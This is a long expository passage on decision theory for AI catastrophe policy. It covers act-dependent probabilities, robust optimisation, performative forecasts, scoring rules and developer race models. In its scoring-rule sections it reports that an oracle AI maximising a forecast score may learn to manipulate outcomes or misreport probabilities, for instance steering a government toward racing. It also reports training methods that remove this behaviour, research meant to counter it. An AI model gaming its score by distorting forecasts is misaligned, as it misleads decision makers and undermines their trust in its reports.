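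Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, objects that this approach never makes explicit how the archer influences the result. Karni's model therefore includes actions and replaces states with "effects". Effects settle bets as states do, but an action can change how likely an effect is. In one example, a woman can take a genetic test for a mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and then decide whether to have her ovaries removed. The surgery does not change whether she has the mutation, but it changes her chance of getting cancer. Karni derives a separate set of probabilities for each action from preferences over plans of this kind, and the decision maker updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule when a test result arrives.

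Karni also points out that in Savage's framework, bets reveal a person's probabilities only if a prize is worth the same to that person in every state, and that no choice in the framework can test whether it is. This assumption is a poor one for catastrophes. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 30%, but expects money to be worth a tenth as much afterwards, would bet as if the risk were about 4%. In a survey, Dreze and Rustichini prove a version of the archer theorem in which the value of a prize can depend on the state.

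### Cautious countries and effective rules

Cautious countries may be more likely to regulate, which can mislead a government that uses probabilities given the act. Suppose there are many countries, half cautious and half careless, and each faces its own possible AI catastrophe. The risk is 5% in a cautious country and 30% in a careless one, whether or not the country regulates. Nine in ten cautious countries regulate, but only one in ten careless countries do. The risk is then 7.5% among countries that regulate and 27.5% among those that race.

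From here on, suppose survival is worth 100 without regulation and 80 with it, and catastrophe is worth 0 either way. Jeffrey's formula with these conditional probabilities gives 74 for regulating and 72.5 for racing. Yet either kind of country would do better by racing, since a cautious one would get 95 rather than 76 and a careless one would get 70 rather than 56. Strict regulation goes with low risk here because cautious countries tend to regulate, so a country that adopts it for its safety record reduces the value of survival without making catastrophe less likely.

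Philosophers call a theory evidential, rather than causal, if it uses these conditional probabilities. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper first published in 1978, gave a standard version of the causal theory. They proposed that a decision maker should ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the resulting formula, which for a policy amounts to

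$$U(a)=\sum_s P(a\mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} s)\,u(a,s).$$

The expression $a\mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} s$ means "if we did $a$, then $s$ would happen". A country that does not know its own type would face a 17.5% risk whatever it did, so racing is worth 82.5 to it and regulating 66.

According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), examples with this structure convinced Jeffrey that the best act doesn't always have the highest conditional expected utility. Jeffrey first added the requirement that the act be ratifiable, meaning that it is still the best one assuming the decision maker has chosen it. Regulating fails this test because a country that has decided to regulate has good evidence that it is cautious, and a cautious country does better by racing.

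In the later text *Decision*, Jeffrey argued instead that such cases aren't real decisions. In a real decision, the probability of an outcome given an act stays the same as the person becomes more or less likely to perform that act. Here it changes, because as a government becomes more confident that its country is cautious, it becomes more likely to regulate, and its risk approaches 5% with or without regulation. On this view, the government is finding out what kind of country it governs. Jeffrey's argument seems right for a government that can check how careful its own engineers are before it decides. Once it has accounted for that, the two readings agree. An adviser who has only the accident records of many countries can't account for it.

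### Guarding against the worst distribution

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like stock, transport and production, often meet milder versions of this problem. Luo and Mehrotra (2018) mention several examples in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*. Spending on a transport network before a disaster makes its links less likely to fail. Building a pilot plant reduces the uncertainty about how much a chemical process will yield, without changing the process itself.

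They write the general problem as

$$\min_{x\in X}\Big\{f(x)+\max_{P\in\mathcal P(x)}\mathbb E_P\big[h(x,\xi)\big]\Big\}.$$

The planner picks a decision $x$ from the set $X$. The cost $f(x)$ is certain, and the cost $h(x,\xi)$ depends on an uncertain quantity $\xi$, such as demand or the number of failed links. Each decision has an ambiguity set $\mathcal P(x)$ of probability distributions that the planner guards against. The inner maximum finds the distribution in $\mathcal P(x)$ that gives the decision its highest expected cost, and the outer minimum finds the decision whose worst-case expected cost is lowest. With payoffs instead of costs, this is maxmin expected utility with a separate set for each act. If every decision has the same set, it becomes ordinary maxmin.

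Luo and Mehrotra's paper covers five kinds of ambiguity set. One puts upper and lower limits on the probability of each scenario and on averages, such as average demand. Another keeps the average and the spread of $\xi$ close to estimated values. The other three contain every distribution within a certain distance of a reference distribution, and they differ in how they measure that distance. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. A $\phi$-divergence uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions give each scenario. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

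In the three distance-based sets, the reference distribution is the same for every decision, and only the permitted distance changes with $x$. A planner can use them to represent a decision that makes the future harder to predict. They are less suitable for AI regulation, which is meant to lower the central estimate from 30% to 5%. Limits on the probability of each scenario can represent both kinds of change, because each limit can be a different function of $x$.

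If catastrophe and safety are the only outcomes, all five kinds of set reduce to a range for one probability. The choice between them matters when the government distinguishes between scenarios such as a new pathogen and a power failure. The Wasserstein distance can treat a small power failure and a slightly larger one as close, while a $\phi$-divergence ignores how similar two scenarios are.

### A lower risk with a wider range

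The government in the earlier example faces a 30% risk of catastrophe if it races and a 5% risk if it regulates. At those figures, racing is worth 70 and regulating is worth 76. If each risk estimate could be off by two percentage points, the worst cases are 32% and 7%, and regulating is still better. But if the regulatory regime is untried and its risk could be as high as 20%, racing has the better worst case.

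| Policy | Central estimate | Range | Value in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30% | 28–32% | 68 |
| Regulate, familiar regime | 5% | 3–7% | 74.4 |
| Regulate, untried regime | 5% | 3–20% | 64 |

Regulation loses in the last row, even though the highest risk in its range is well below the lowest risk under racing. The policy lowers the risk but makes it more ambiguous. Because regulation also gives up a fifth of the benefits, it loses if its worst-case risk is above 15%. In the climate survey that Berger and colleagues used, stronger policy reduced the disagreement between experts, so aversion to ambiguity favoured action. An untried AI regime could increase disagreement, and aversion to ambiguity would then count against it.

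If the government pooled these ranges into a single set and used it for both policies, racing would rank higher no matter how well the regulation worked, as in the original racing table.

The narrow range for racing is at least as questionable as the wide one for regulation. No country has raced to build AI more capable than people and seen the results, so the risk of racing may be just as uncertain. If that risk could be as high as 37% instead of 32%, racing's worst case would fall to 63, one point below regulation's. Giving the status quo a narrow range only because it is familiar nearly decides the comparison in its favor.

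Maxmin also ignores how likely the bad end of a range is. Suppose the government gives 90% weight to a 5% risk under regulation and 10% weight to a 20% risk, while for racing it gives equal weight to risks of 28% and 32%. Under the smooth rule with a square root, regulation is then worth 74.8 in payoff units and racing 70.0. Regulation, the untried regime, loses only if the government treats the 20% risk as certain to be the right estimate or is extremely averse to ambiguity.

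### Why the problem is harder to solve

A government choosing between two policies can work out the worst case for each and compare them. But a real policy has many settings, such as the model size that triggers a safety test and the number of inspectors, and the government can't check every combination. It needs an algorithm that searches over decisions and distributions together.

The usual method removes the inner search for the worst distribution. For a given decision, this search is often a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program that has one variable for each constraint of the original and minimises where the original maximises. Replacing the inner maximum with its dual gives the planner a single minimisation over decisions and dual variables. Each dual variable $\lambda_i$ is multiplied by a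 constant if the ambiguity set is fixed, but by a function $\vartheta_i(x)$ if the set changes with the decision $x$, in which case both factors are unknown.

Products like $\lambda_i\vartheta_i(x)$ generally make the problem non-convex. An algorithm that improves its answer in small steps can then stop at a decision that is better than its neighbours but worse than one further away. Luo and Mehrotra cite a proof by Nohadani and Sharma that even a simple related problem, with linear costs and limits that change linearly with the decision, is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance of it efficiently.

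Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, tested whether letting the set change with the decision is worth the extra work. In their first problem, a shop sets prices and orders stock before it knows the demand. Raising a product's price reduces demand for it and increases demand for similar products. In the second problem, a company decides where to open facilities, and each new facility attracts customers. They solved each problem twice, once with a set that changes with the decision and once with a fixed set, and compared how the two solutions performed on new data.

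Letting the set change with the decision reduced average costs by up to 11% in the shop problem and up to 7% in the facility problem. It also reduced disappointment, the amount by which the actual cost exceeds the cost the model predicted, by up to 65%. Some disappointment is normal, because the option that looks best is often one whose cost the planner has underestimated. The shop gained more when prices had a stronger effect on average demand, but the effect of prices on the spread of demand made little difference.

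Letting the set change with the decision took 2 to 25 times as much computing time as a fixed set for medium and large shop problems, and 2 to 12 times as much for facility problems. The largest shop problem, with three products and 5,000 demand scenarios, took about 25 minutes. With a fixed set, the shop problems took less than a minute on average.

These savings are probably close to the best case. Rahimian and Mehrotra generated the test demand from the same response formula they gave the model with the changing set. The tests therefore measure the benefit of knowing how demand responds, but don't show how much a planner would lose by getting the response wrong. In the facility problem, they made some distant sites especially attractive to customers, because otherwise the two models would have tended to choose the same places. Their charts also plot the upper end of a 95% confidence interval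 for the saving, rather than the average saving.

### Who supplies the set

Luo and Mehrotra suggest that planners estimate $\mathcal P(x)$ from past decisions, or make several trial decisions and collect data under each, then fit a statistical model and extend it to untried decisions. A shop can do this within months by charging different prices. Past AI policies could mislead a government, as in the case of the cautious countries, because careful governments may have adopted most of the strict policies. Assigning trial rules at random would remove that problem, but it would not produce a record of catastrophes to learn from.

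For AI catastrophe, the ranges have to come largely from expert judgement, data on lesser accidents, or models of how developers and states behave. An expert may find it easier to give a range for each policy than to describe a complete response function. But maxmin uses only the bad end of each range, where the expert has the least evidence. In the example, maxmin favours regulation if its worst-case risk is 14% but not if it is 16%, and probably no one can estimate the risk precisely enough to tell these apart.

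This makes the method easy to abuse. An opponent of regulation can suggest that an untried rule might go badly wrong, and a supporter can say the same about racing. The government could require an explanation of how a policy would change the risk before adding a probability to the set. It could then accept the argument that regulation raises the risk by letting careless rivals take the lead, but reject the bare claim that something might go wrong. A strict version of this test would also exclude dangers that nobody has imagined.

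### When the two forms agree

For a single choice among listed policies, giving each policy its own set of probabilities adds nothing in principle to a fixed set of response functions. Worldviews A, B and C from the fixed-prior approach already give an ambiguity set for each policy, with risks of 2%, 60% and 20% for racing and 1%, 20% and 35% for regulating. With the original payoffs, the worst cases are still 43 for racing and 52 for regulating.

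The conversion also works in reverse: someone who starts with a range for each policy can pair every permitted risk under racing with every permitted risk under regulation and call each pair a worldview. A fixed set of these worldviews gives each policy the same worst case as before. The smooth rule also gives the same results, as long as each policy's risks keep their weights, because it evaluates one policy at a time. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, similarly argues that the bets of someone who can influence the odds need not conflict with Savage's framework, at least as far as an observer can see.

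The two forms can lead to different choices when the result depends on which risks under different policies are paired. Suppose the government considers tossing a coin between racing and regulating. Under worldview B, the coin is worth the average of 43 and 64, or 53.5. It is worth more under A and C, so its worst case is 53.5, which is better than the worst case of 52 from regulating outright. With only a separate range for each policy, the government would have to allow for B's risk under racing together with C's risk under regulation, even though no single expert holds both of those pessimistic views. The coin's worst case would then be 47.5, and regulating would be better.

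Few governments would choose an AI policy by tossing a coin, but the same information matters when they learn from experience. Suppose the government gives A, B and C equal weight, chooses to race, and sees no catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe counts against B more than against A or C, so the government's average estimate of the risk under regulation falls from 18.7% to 17.0%. A government that used two unconnected ranges of probabilities, one for each policy, would learn nothing about regulation from racing.

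The evidential reading breaks the equivalence in another way. Among causal theories, Jeffrey prefers one by Brian Skyrms, which evaluates an act under each hypothesis about what causes what and then averages:

$$U(a)=\sum_K P(K)\,\operatorname{des}(a\mid K).$$

If each hypothesis $K$ is a worldview, this is a fixed prior over response functions. An evidential decision maker would use $P(K\mid a)$ instead of $P(K)$, so the weights would change with the act. If a country does not know whether it is cautious, deciding to regulate would raise its weight on "we are cautious", a change that no fixed prior over what regulation causes can reproduce.

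Separate sets are most useful when the government can't put weights on what its rivals expect. With this section's payoffs and an exact 30% risk under racing, racing is worth 70. Regulating is worth 52 in the worst case if the rivals might all speed up, but a commitment that removed this possibility would raise the value of regulating to 76. The government still has to work out how its rivals would respond to a commitment to find out whether it would do that.

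## Forecasting an outcome that reacts to the forecast

A government's commitment can change the risk of catastrophe because its rivals hear about it and revise their plans. A published forecast can have the same effect, even if the forecaster only means to describe the danger.

The sociologist Robert Merton described one form of this problem, which he called the self-fulfilling prophecy, in 1948. In his example, depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, so they withdraw their money and the bank fails. A forecast can also make itself false. If a traffic service announces that a road is clear, drivers may switch to it and cause a jam. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts an earlier argument by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who wrote in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did, so theory and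 statistics alone could never make such forecasts reliable.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered this pessimism in a paper on prices, and Herbert Simon did so in a paper on elections, where a poll may draw voters towards the leader or towards the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which affect nothing, from public ones. Let $R(q)$ be the probability that results when a forecaster publishes the figure $q$. A public forecast is correct if

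$$R(q)=q,$$

which makes it a fixed point. All three economists found that a fixed point exists whenever $R$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Simon's argument can be shown on a square graph with the published figure along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, both running from 0% to 100%. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve for $R$ starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, so at least one published figure is a correct forecast.

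### A public that reacts gradually

Suppose people take more care as the published risk of an AI catastrophe rises, so that

$$R(q)=0.5-0.4q.$$

If the published forecast is zero, the risk is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast lowers the risk by 0.4 points. A forecast of $q$ therefore produces a risk of $R(q)=0.5-0.4q$. The forecast is accurate when $R(q)=q$, which gives $q=0.5/1.4$, or about 35.7%. Publishing that forecast lowers the risk from 50% to that level.

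The forecaster could find this figure by trial and error if repeated trials were possible. Publishing a forecast of 50% lowers the risk to 30%. Correcting the forecast to 30% reassures people, and the risk rises to 38%. Further corrections give 34.8% and then 36.1%. The results approach 35.7% because each forecast's error is 0.4 times as large as the previous one.

### Regulators who act at 20%

Now suppose the risk is 30% unless regulators step in, which they do only if the forecast is at least 20%, and that their rules cut the risk to 5%. Any forecast below 20% leaves the risk at 30%, and any forecast of 20% or more reduces it to 5%, so no forecast is correct. The pencil argument fails here because the curve jumps over the diagonal at 20%.

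*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports the objection that continuous reactions are so unlike real social behaviour that the 1954 result rarely applies. Regulation does often come in jumps, since a legislature either passes a bill or does not. But a forecaster seldom knows exactly which published figure would trigger action. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 15% to 25%, the forecaster's own estimate of the risk falls steadily from 30% to 5% as the published figure rises across that range. The correct forecast is then about 19.3%, which leaves a 43% chance that the regulators act. That forecast is correct only until the regulators decide, after which the risk is either 5% or 30%.

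Trial and error would not find that figure either. A forecast that starts at 20% would be corrected to 17.5%, then 23.8%, then 8.1%, and would then alternate between 30% and 5% forever. Each correction overshoots by more than the last because an extra point in the forecast here lowers the risk by 2.5 points.

A forecaster who knows the threshold can also randomise. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can efficiently learn randomised forecasts that match outcomes on average, however abruptly people react. Here, the forecaster could publish 19.9% six times in ten and 20% the other four times. The average forecast and the average risk would both be about 20%. But the risk would be 30% whenever the forecast was 19.9% and 5% whenever it was 20%, so the forecasts match the risk only for someone who treats 19.9% and 20% as practically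 the same.

It is also a poor way to protect people. A forecaster who always published 20% would be wrong every time but would keep the risk at 5%. Perdomo gives a more extreme example, in which forecasts pass every statistical test of this kind but explain none of the variation in outcomes. The method also relies on many rounds of forecasts and results, and an AI catastrophe severe enough to matter here would provide at most one round.

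### Two correct forecasts

Suppose instead that governments stay calm if the forecast is below 25%, which keeps the risk at 5%, but race out of fear if it is 25% or higher, which raises the risk to 40%. A published forecast of either 5% or 40% would then be accurate.

Forecasters can't use accuracy to choose between these forecasts, but the choice matters more than any error a careful forecaster is likely to make. An institute that publishes 40% can truthfully say afterwards that the race proved it right, and its critics can reply, just as truthfully, that 5% would also have been right and much better for everyone.

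*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a continuous example in which a newspaper's AI system forecasts a bank run and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct if published. If the newspaper kept revising its forecast in response to readers' reactions, a first forecast of 55% would fall to 10% and one of 65% would rise to 90%, so whether the bank probably survived would depend on the first forecast.

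### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Machine learning researchers encountered this problem in systems that make predictions about large numbers of people. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and defines two standards for judging a prediction rule. A rule is performatively stable if no other rule would have a smaller expected error on the data that appear once the first rule is in use. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest expected error when each rule is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

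Engineers usually respond to changing data by retraining the system, which amounts to the trial and error described above. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a stable rule if the measure of error is suitably curved and people do not react too strongly to changes in the rule. But the stable rule can differ from the optimal one. In a version of their biased coin example, the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 72.2%, which equals the resulting chance of heads. The optimal forecast is 75%, even though the chance of heads is then 72.5%, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

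The same thing happens when someone pays forecasters for accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, counting the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. If the forecast is $q$ and the true probability is $r$, the expected penalty is

$$(q-r)^2+r(1-r).$$

The first term measures the forecaster's error. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when $r$ is 50%. When the forecast cannot affect $r$, the forecaster controls only the first term and does best by reporting honestly. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. When the forecast does affect $r$, the forecaster can also gain by making the event more predictable.

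With the gradual reaction $R(q)=0.5-0.4q$, the honest forecast of 35.7% has an expected penalty of 0.2296. The forecaster can lower this to 0.2278 by publishing 38.9%, which frightens people into reducing the true risk to 34.4%. That is further from an even chance, so the outcome is easier to predict. Few people would object to this exaggeration, but the same incentive can increase the risk when the danger is greater. If $R(q)=0.9-0.4q$, the honest forecast is 64.3%, and the forecaster does best by publishing 61.1%, which reassures people and raises the true risk to 65.6%. The forecaster benefits because catastrophe is already the more likely outcome, and raising its probability makes the outcome easier to predict.

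In both examples above, the error equals the strength of the reaction, 0.4, multiplied by the distance between the published figure and 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for any smooth proper score and under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, though a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% can be an exception. They also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes with 948 random reactions, and often found errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

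For events with only two outcomes, some proper scores can keep the forecast's error as small as anyone likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly people react to the forecast. However, these scores make the stakes very uneven. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds, but only a few cents when it is near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

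They were partly concerned about "oracle" AI, a system that would only answer questions and make forecasts, proposed as safer than an AI that can act. An oracle trained to maximise its score might still learn to steer events. They therefore suggest training methods that adjust the forecast while holding the resulting probabilities constant, then update those probabilities and repeat. Such methods tend towards fixed points without favouring the ones that score best.

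That removes the motive for manipulation, but it leaves the choice of fixed point to chance. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable solutions can be far from optimal. In the racing example, 5% and 40% are both stable. A forecaster judged by the Brier score would prefer 5%, where the expected penalty is 0.0475 instead of 0.24, and the public would also want 5%. But if an alarming forecast led to a 99% risk instead of 40%, the expected penalty for correctly forecasting 99% would be only 0.0099, so the same forecaster would prefer the forecast that makes catastrophe nearly certain.

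### One forecast for each response

A forecaster can avoid much of this by publishing a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each response. For the regulators with a threshold of 20%, it would be "30% if the regulators do nothing, 5% if they act". Both figures are right whatever the regulators do, although no single figure could be. For the nervous governments, it would be "5% if they stay calm, 40% if they race". A conditional forecast publishes what the fixed-prior approach calls an expert's response function.

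Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, worked out when conditional forecasts can be correct. In one of their examples, policymakers impose social distancing if a forecast of Covid-19 cases makes a large outbreak more likely than not, and the outbreak happens only if they do not impose it. Any forecast that gives a single probability of an outbreak is wrong, but one that gives a separate probability for each policy can be right. They proved that when the forecaster knows only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast has no further bearing on the outcome once the response is known.

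This condition is demanding. Suppose developers also respond to an alarming report by testing their systems more carefully. The risk if regulators do nothing might then be 20% instead of 30%, and the forecaster would have to account for the developers' response. The condition can also fail if regulators sometimes act on private evidence that the danger is high. Rules introduced after a mild forecast would then suggest high danger, while rules introduced after an alarming forecast might be only weak evidence of it, so "the risk if regulators act" would again depend on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may be hard to justify in practice.

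Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, an ordinary score may not reward it. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm in which a decision maker chooses between options with a 50% and a 25% chance of success. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the decision maker takes the better option, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster is honest about the worse option but falsely gives the better one a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the worse one, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The false forecast is never tested because the decision maker doesn't take the option it describes.

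In AI policy, whether a forecaster has a reason to mislead the government depends on the size of the risks. If the risk is 5% under regulation and 30% under racing, the safer policy is also the more predictable one, and a forecaster has no reason to steer the government away from it. If the risks were 40% and 95%, racing would be much more predictable, and a forecaster who cared only about the score would claim that regulation was even more dangerous than racing, to steer the government toward racing. Boeken and colleagues proved that no ordinary score avoids this kind of problem in general, and examined several ways around it.

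One remedy is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision maker, with a small bonus for accuracy. A forecaster who would suffer in an AI catastrophe already has something like this incentive. This incentive gives the forecaster a reason to steer the government towards the better policy, but not to report every probability accurately. If regulation is the better policy even when the risk from racing is 30%, reporting that risk as 90% changes neither the policy nor the payment.

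Another method is to compare the forecasts with how often the event happens after each response, which takes at least two observed cases of every response that occurs. A third method chooses among the options at random, so that each has some chance of being picked, and gives extra weight to results from the unlikely ones. But no responsible government would agree to race with some fixed probability just to give its forecasters a reason to report honestly.

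*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) instead proposes making forecasters compete. Two or more forecasters give conditional forecasts, and each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision maker towards a predictable option, because that makes forecasting easier for everyone. The decision maker judges each option by its most favourable forecast. In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose one forecaster falsely gives the better option a 20% chance while the other honestly says 50%. The decision maker still takes the better option, and the dishonest forecaster has an expected score of −0.09.

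Hudson proved that, in equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best option and the forecasts for that option are honest. In small experiments, training AI models on this kind of score improved their accuracy and could remove manipulative behavior they had already learned. The incentive to be honest about the other options is weaker, but a forecaster who badly misjudges one runs a risk, because a competitor might persuade the decision maker to take it and profit from the error.

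The main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but forecasters of AI risk are far from that. When experts honestly disagree, a government that goes by the most favourable forecast for each policy follows the most optimistic expert. In the fixed-prior example, worldview A gave the lowest risk of the three for both racing and regulating, so the government would ignore B and C and race.

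Nobody can observe what would have happened under the policy that the government rejected, so the shortage of evidence that affected the fixed-prior approach remains. Conditional forecasts also leave out how likely each response is. A family wondering whether to worry, or an insurer setting a premium, still needs a single probability. To get one, somebody has to predict what regulators will do after reading the forecast, and publishing that prediction may change what they do.

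### Do forecasts of AI catastrophe defeat themselves?

Forecasts of AI catastrophe now reach enough people for these effects to matter. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 millions of people learned that AI researchers put the risk at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that such warnings tend to reduce the danger, since people who expect a disaster prepare for it. It suggests that this creates a dilemma for climate scientists. If they predict severe warming and governments respond, the prediction will look too gloomy, but if they predict milder warming because they expect a response, governments may no longer see a reason to act. The same problem arises with the regulators who have a 20% threshold. If a forecaster trusts them to act and therefore publishes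 5%, they will do nothing.

The essay recommends conditional forecasts, partly because they would show when AI experts disagree only about which policies to expect. The researcher Stefan Schubert uses the term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how much society will adapt to a danger it can see coming. A forecaster with this bias would announce a 30% risk, for example, without considering how regulators would respond. That figure would be accurate only if nobody acted.

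It is hard to tell from outcomes alone how common the bias is. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, people may have prevented it, or it may never have been likely. Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and count on a response that never comes. Which mistake is more common depends on whether warnings change behaviour.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has made a version of the argument that a forecast of catastrophe can be self-defeating. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he says that if p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, is high, all of humanity will at some point align to prevent it. He calls this a "self-modulating aspect" of the risk and a reason for optimism.

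Even if Pichai is right about the reaction, the risk may not be low. With $R(q)=0.5-0.4q$, people respond to every increase in the forecast, but the correct forecast is still 35.7%. To bring it down to 5% from the same starting risk of 50%, each extra percentage point in the forecast would have to lower the risk by nine points. The argument also becomes weaker as more people believe it, because someone who hears that humanity will rally and concludes that the danger is small has less reason to join in.

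Pichai's critics doubt that the reaction he expects will happen. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes policymakers in Washington who think the companies have their AI systems under control, and people in the industry who expect regulation to solve the problem, so that each group is counting on the other. The supplement adds that governments had produced nothing close to a serious response by August 2025, and it objects to a chief executive building a technology in the hope that others will rally against its dangers.

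If everyone leaves the rallying to someone else, a higher forecast lowers the risk very little. With a reaction a quarter as strong, so that each extra point in the forecast lowered the risk by only 0.1 points, the correct forecast would rise from 35.7% to 45.5%. The critics' point persuasively explains why a reaction might be slow, but it does not rule out a sudden one later, and Pichai said only that humanity would align "at some point". The danger may arrive quickly, however, and a reaction that comes too late would not reduce it.

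### A prediction and a recommendation

Two long scenarios by overlapping groups at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, deal with this problem differently. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe month by month how AI might come to exceed human abilities. They present the scenario as their best guess, informed by trends and about 25 tabletop exercises, and say it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". They also hope to start a wide conversation about how to steer towards good futures.

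The aims of predicting events and helping readers steer them can conflict. If readers steer successfully, events will depart from the scenario, and it will look like a poor prediction partly because it was influential. *AI 2027* reduces the conflict by having two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The race ending was written first, and the slowdown was added to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same premises. The pair resembles a conditional forecast, but each ending is a single detailed story, and neither gives a probability of catastrophe for every policy a government might consider.

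The title caused a simpler misunderstanding. In November 2025, the writers added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Readers who took 2027 as a firm prediction were reacting to their own misreading of the forecast, which put the date earlier than the writers' estimates supported.

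*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, though one it considers plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040. If the two governments ignore the plan and superintelligence arrives in 2030, that will not count against the recommendation the way it would against a prediction.

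A recommendation still depends on predictions. Its readers need to know what would happen if the governments followed the plan and if they did not, preferably with probabilities. They also need to know whether the governments could be persuaded. In a comment on the announcement, one reader argues that the plan assumes, without saying so, that political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, and that it overlooks the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies.

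The plan's plausibility may depend partly on how many people find it plausible. If each government would slow down only if it expected the other to do the same, widespread belief in the plan could help bring about the cooperation it describes, while widespread doubt could be enough to make it fail. A forecaster estimating the plan's probability of success would then again have two correct forecasts to choose between.

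## Treating the risk as the result of a race between AI developers

AI developers face the same problem of expectations as governments. A developer that would gladly slow down if its competitors did may keep racing if it expects them to race. Several economists therefore set out what each developer can do and what it wants, solve for an equilibrium, and calculate the probability of catastrophe from the developers' choices in that equilibrium. On this view, starting with a prior on catastrophe misdescribes the problem. Similarly, an economist studying how a tax would affect the price of wheat would not start with a fixed prior over wheat prices, because the price results from what farmers and buyers do.

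Few people doubt that AI developers face competitive pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor if it delays a release for more testing. Economists disagree about how strong this pressure is and what would relieve it.

### Cutting safety to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model simple enough to solve by hand. Each of $n$ developers has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is $s$, the AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

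A developer gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a competitor's AI works, the developer gets $1-e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between developers. At $e=0$ a developer does not care who wins, and at $e=1$ it finds a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. In equilibrium, all developers choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $es$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon es/\mu$. But it might have won anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance when

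$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. With two developers, $\mu=1$ and full enmity, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely, while doubling the number of developers raises it to 75%. A larger $\mu$ also makes the race safer, since skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two developers, full enmity and $\mu=2$, the risk is zero if neither knows any capability, including its own. If each knows only its own, a weak developer takes risks to make up for its weakness. Sometimes both are weak, so even the winner has taken such risks, and the overall risk is 33%. If both know each other's capability as well, the leader considers only its lead over the runner-up and chooses as much safety as it can while keeping overtaking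 unattractive. When the race is close, it chooses very little safety, however skilled both developers are, and the overall risk is 42%.

In this model, the risk is always lowest when developers know no one's capability, including their own. Publishing all capabilities is sometimes safer than having each developer know only its own. If enmity and $\mu$ are both one half, the risk is 78% when developers know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's.

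Each developer in this model chooses its level of safety once, so it can't respond when a competitor neglects safety, or slow down to see whether others follow.

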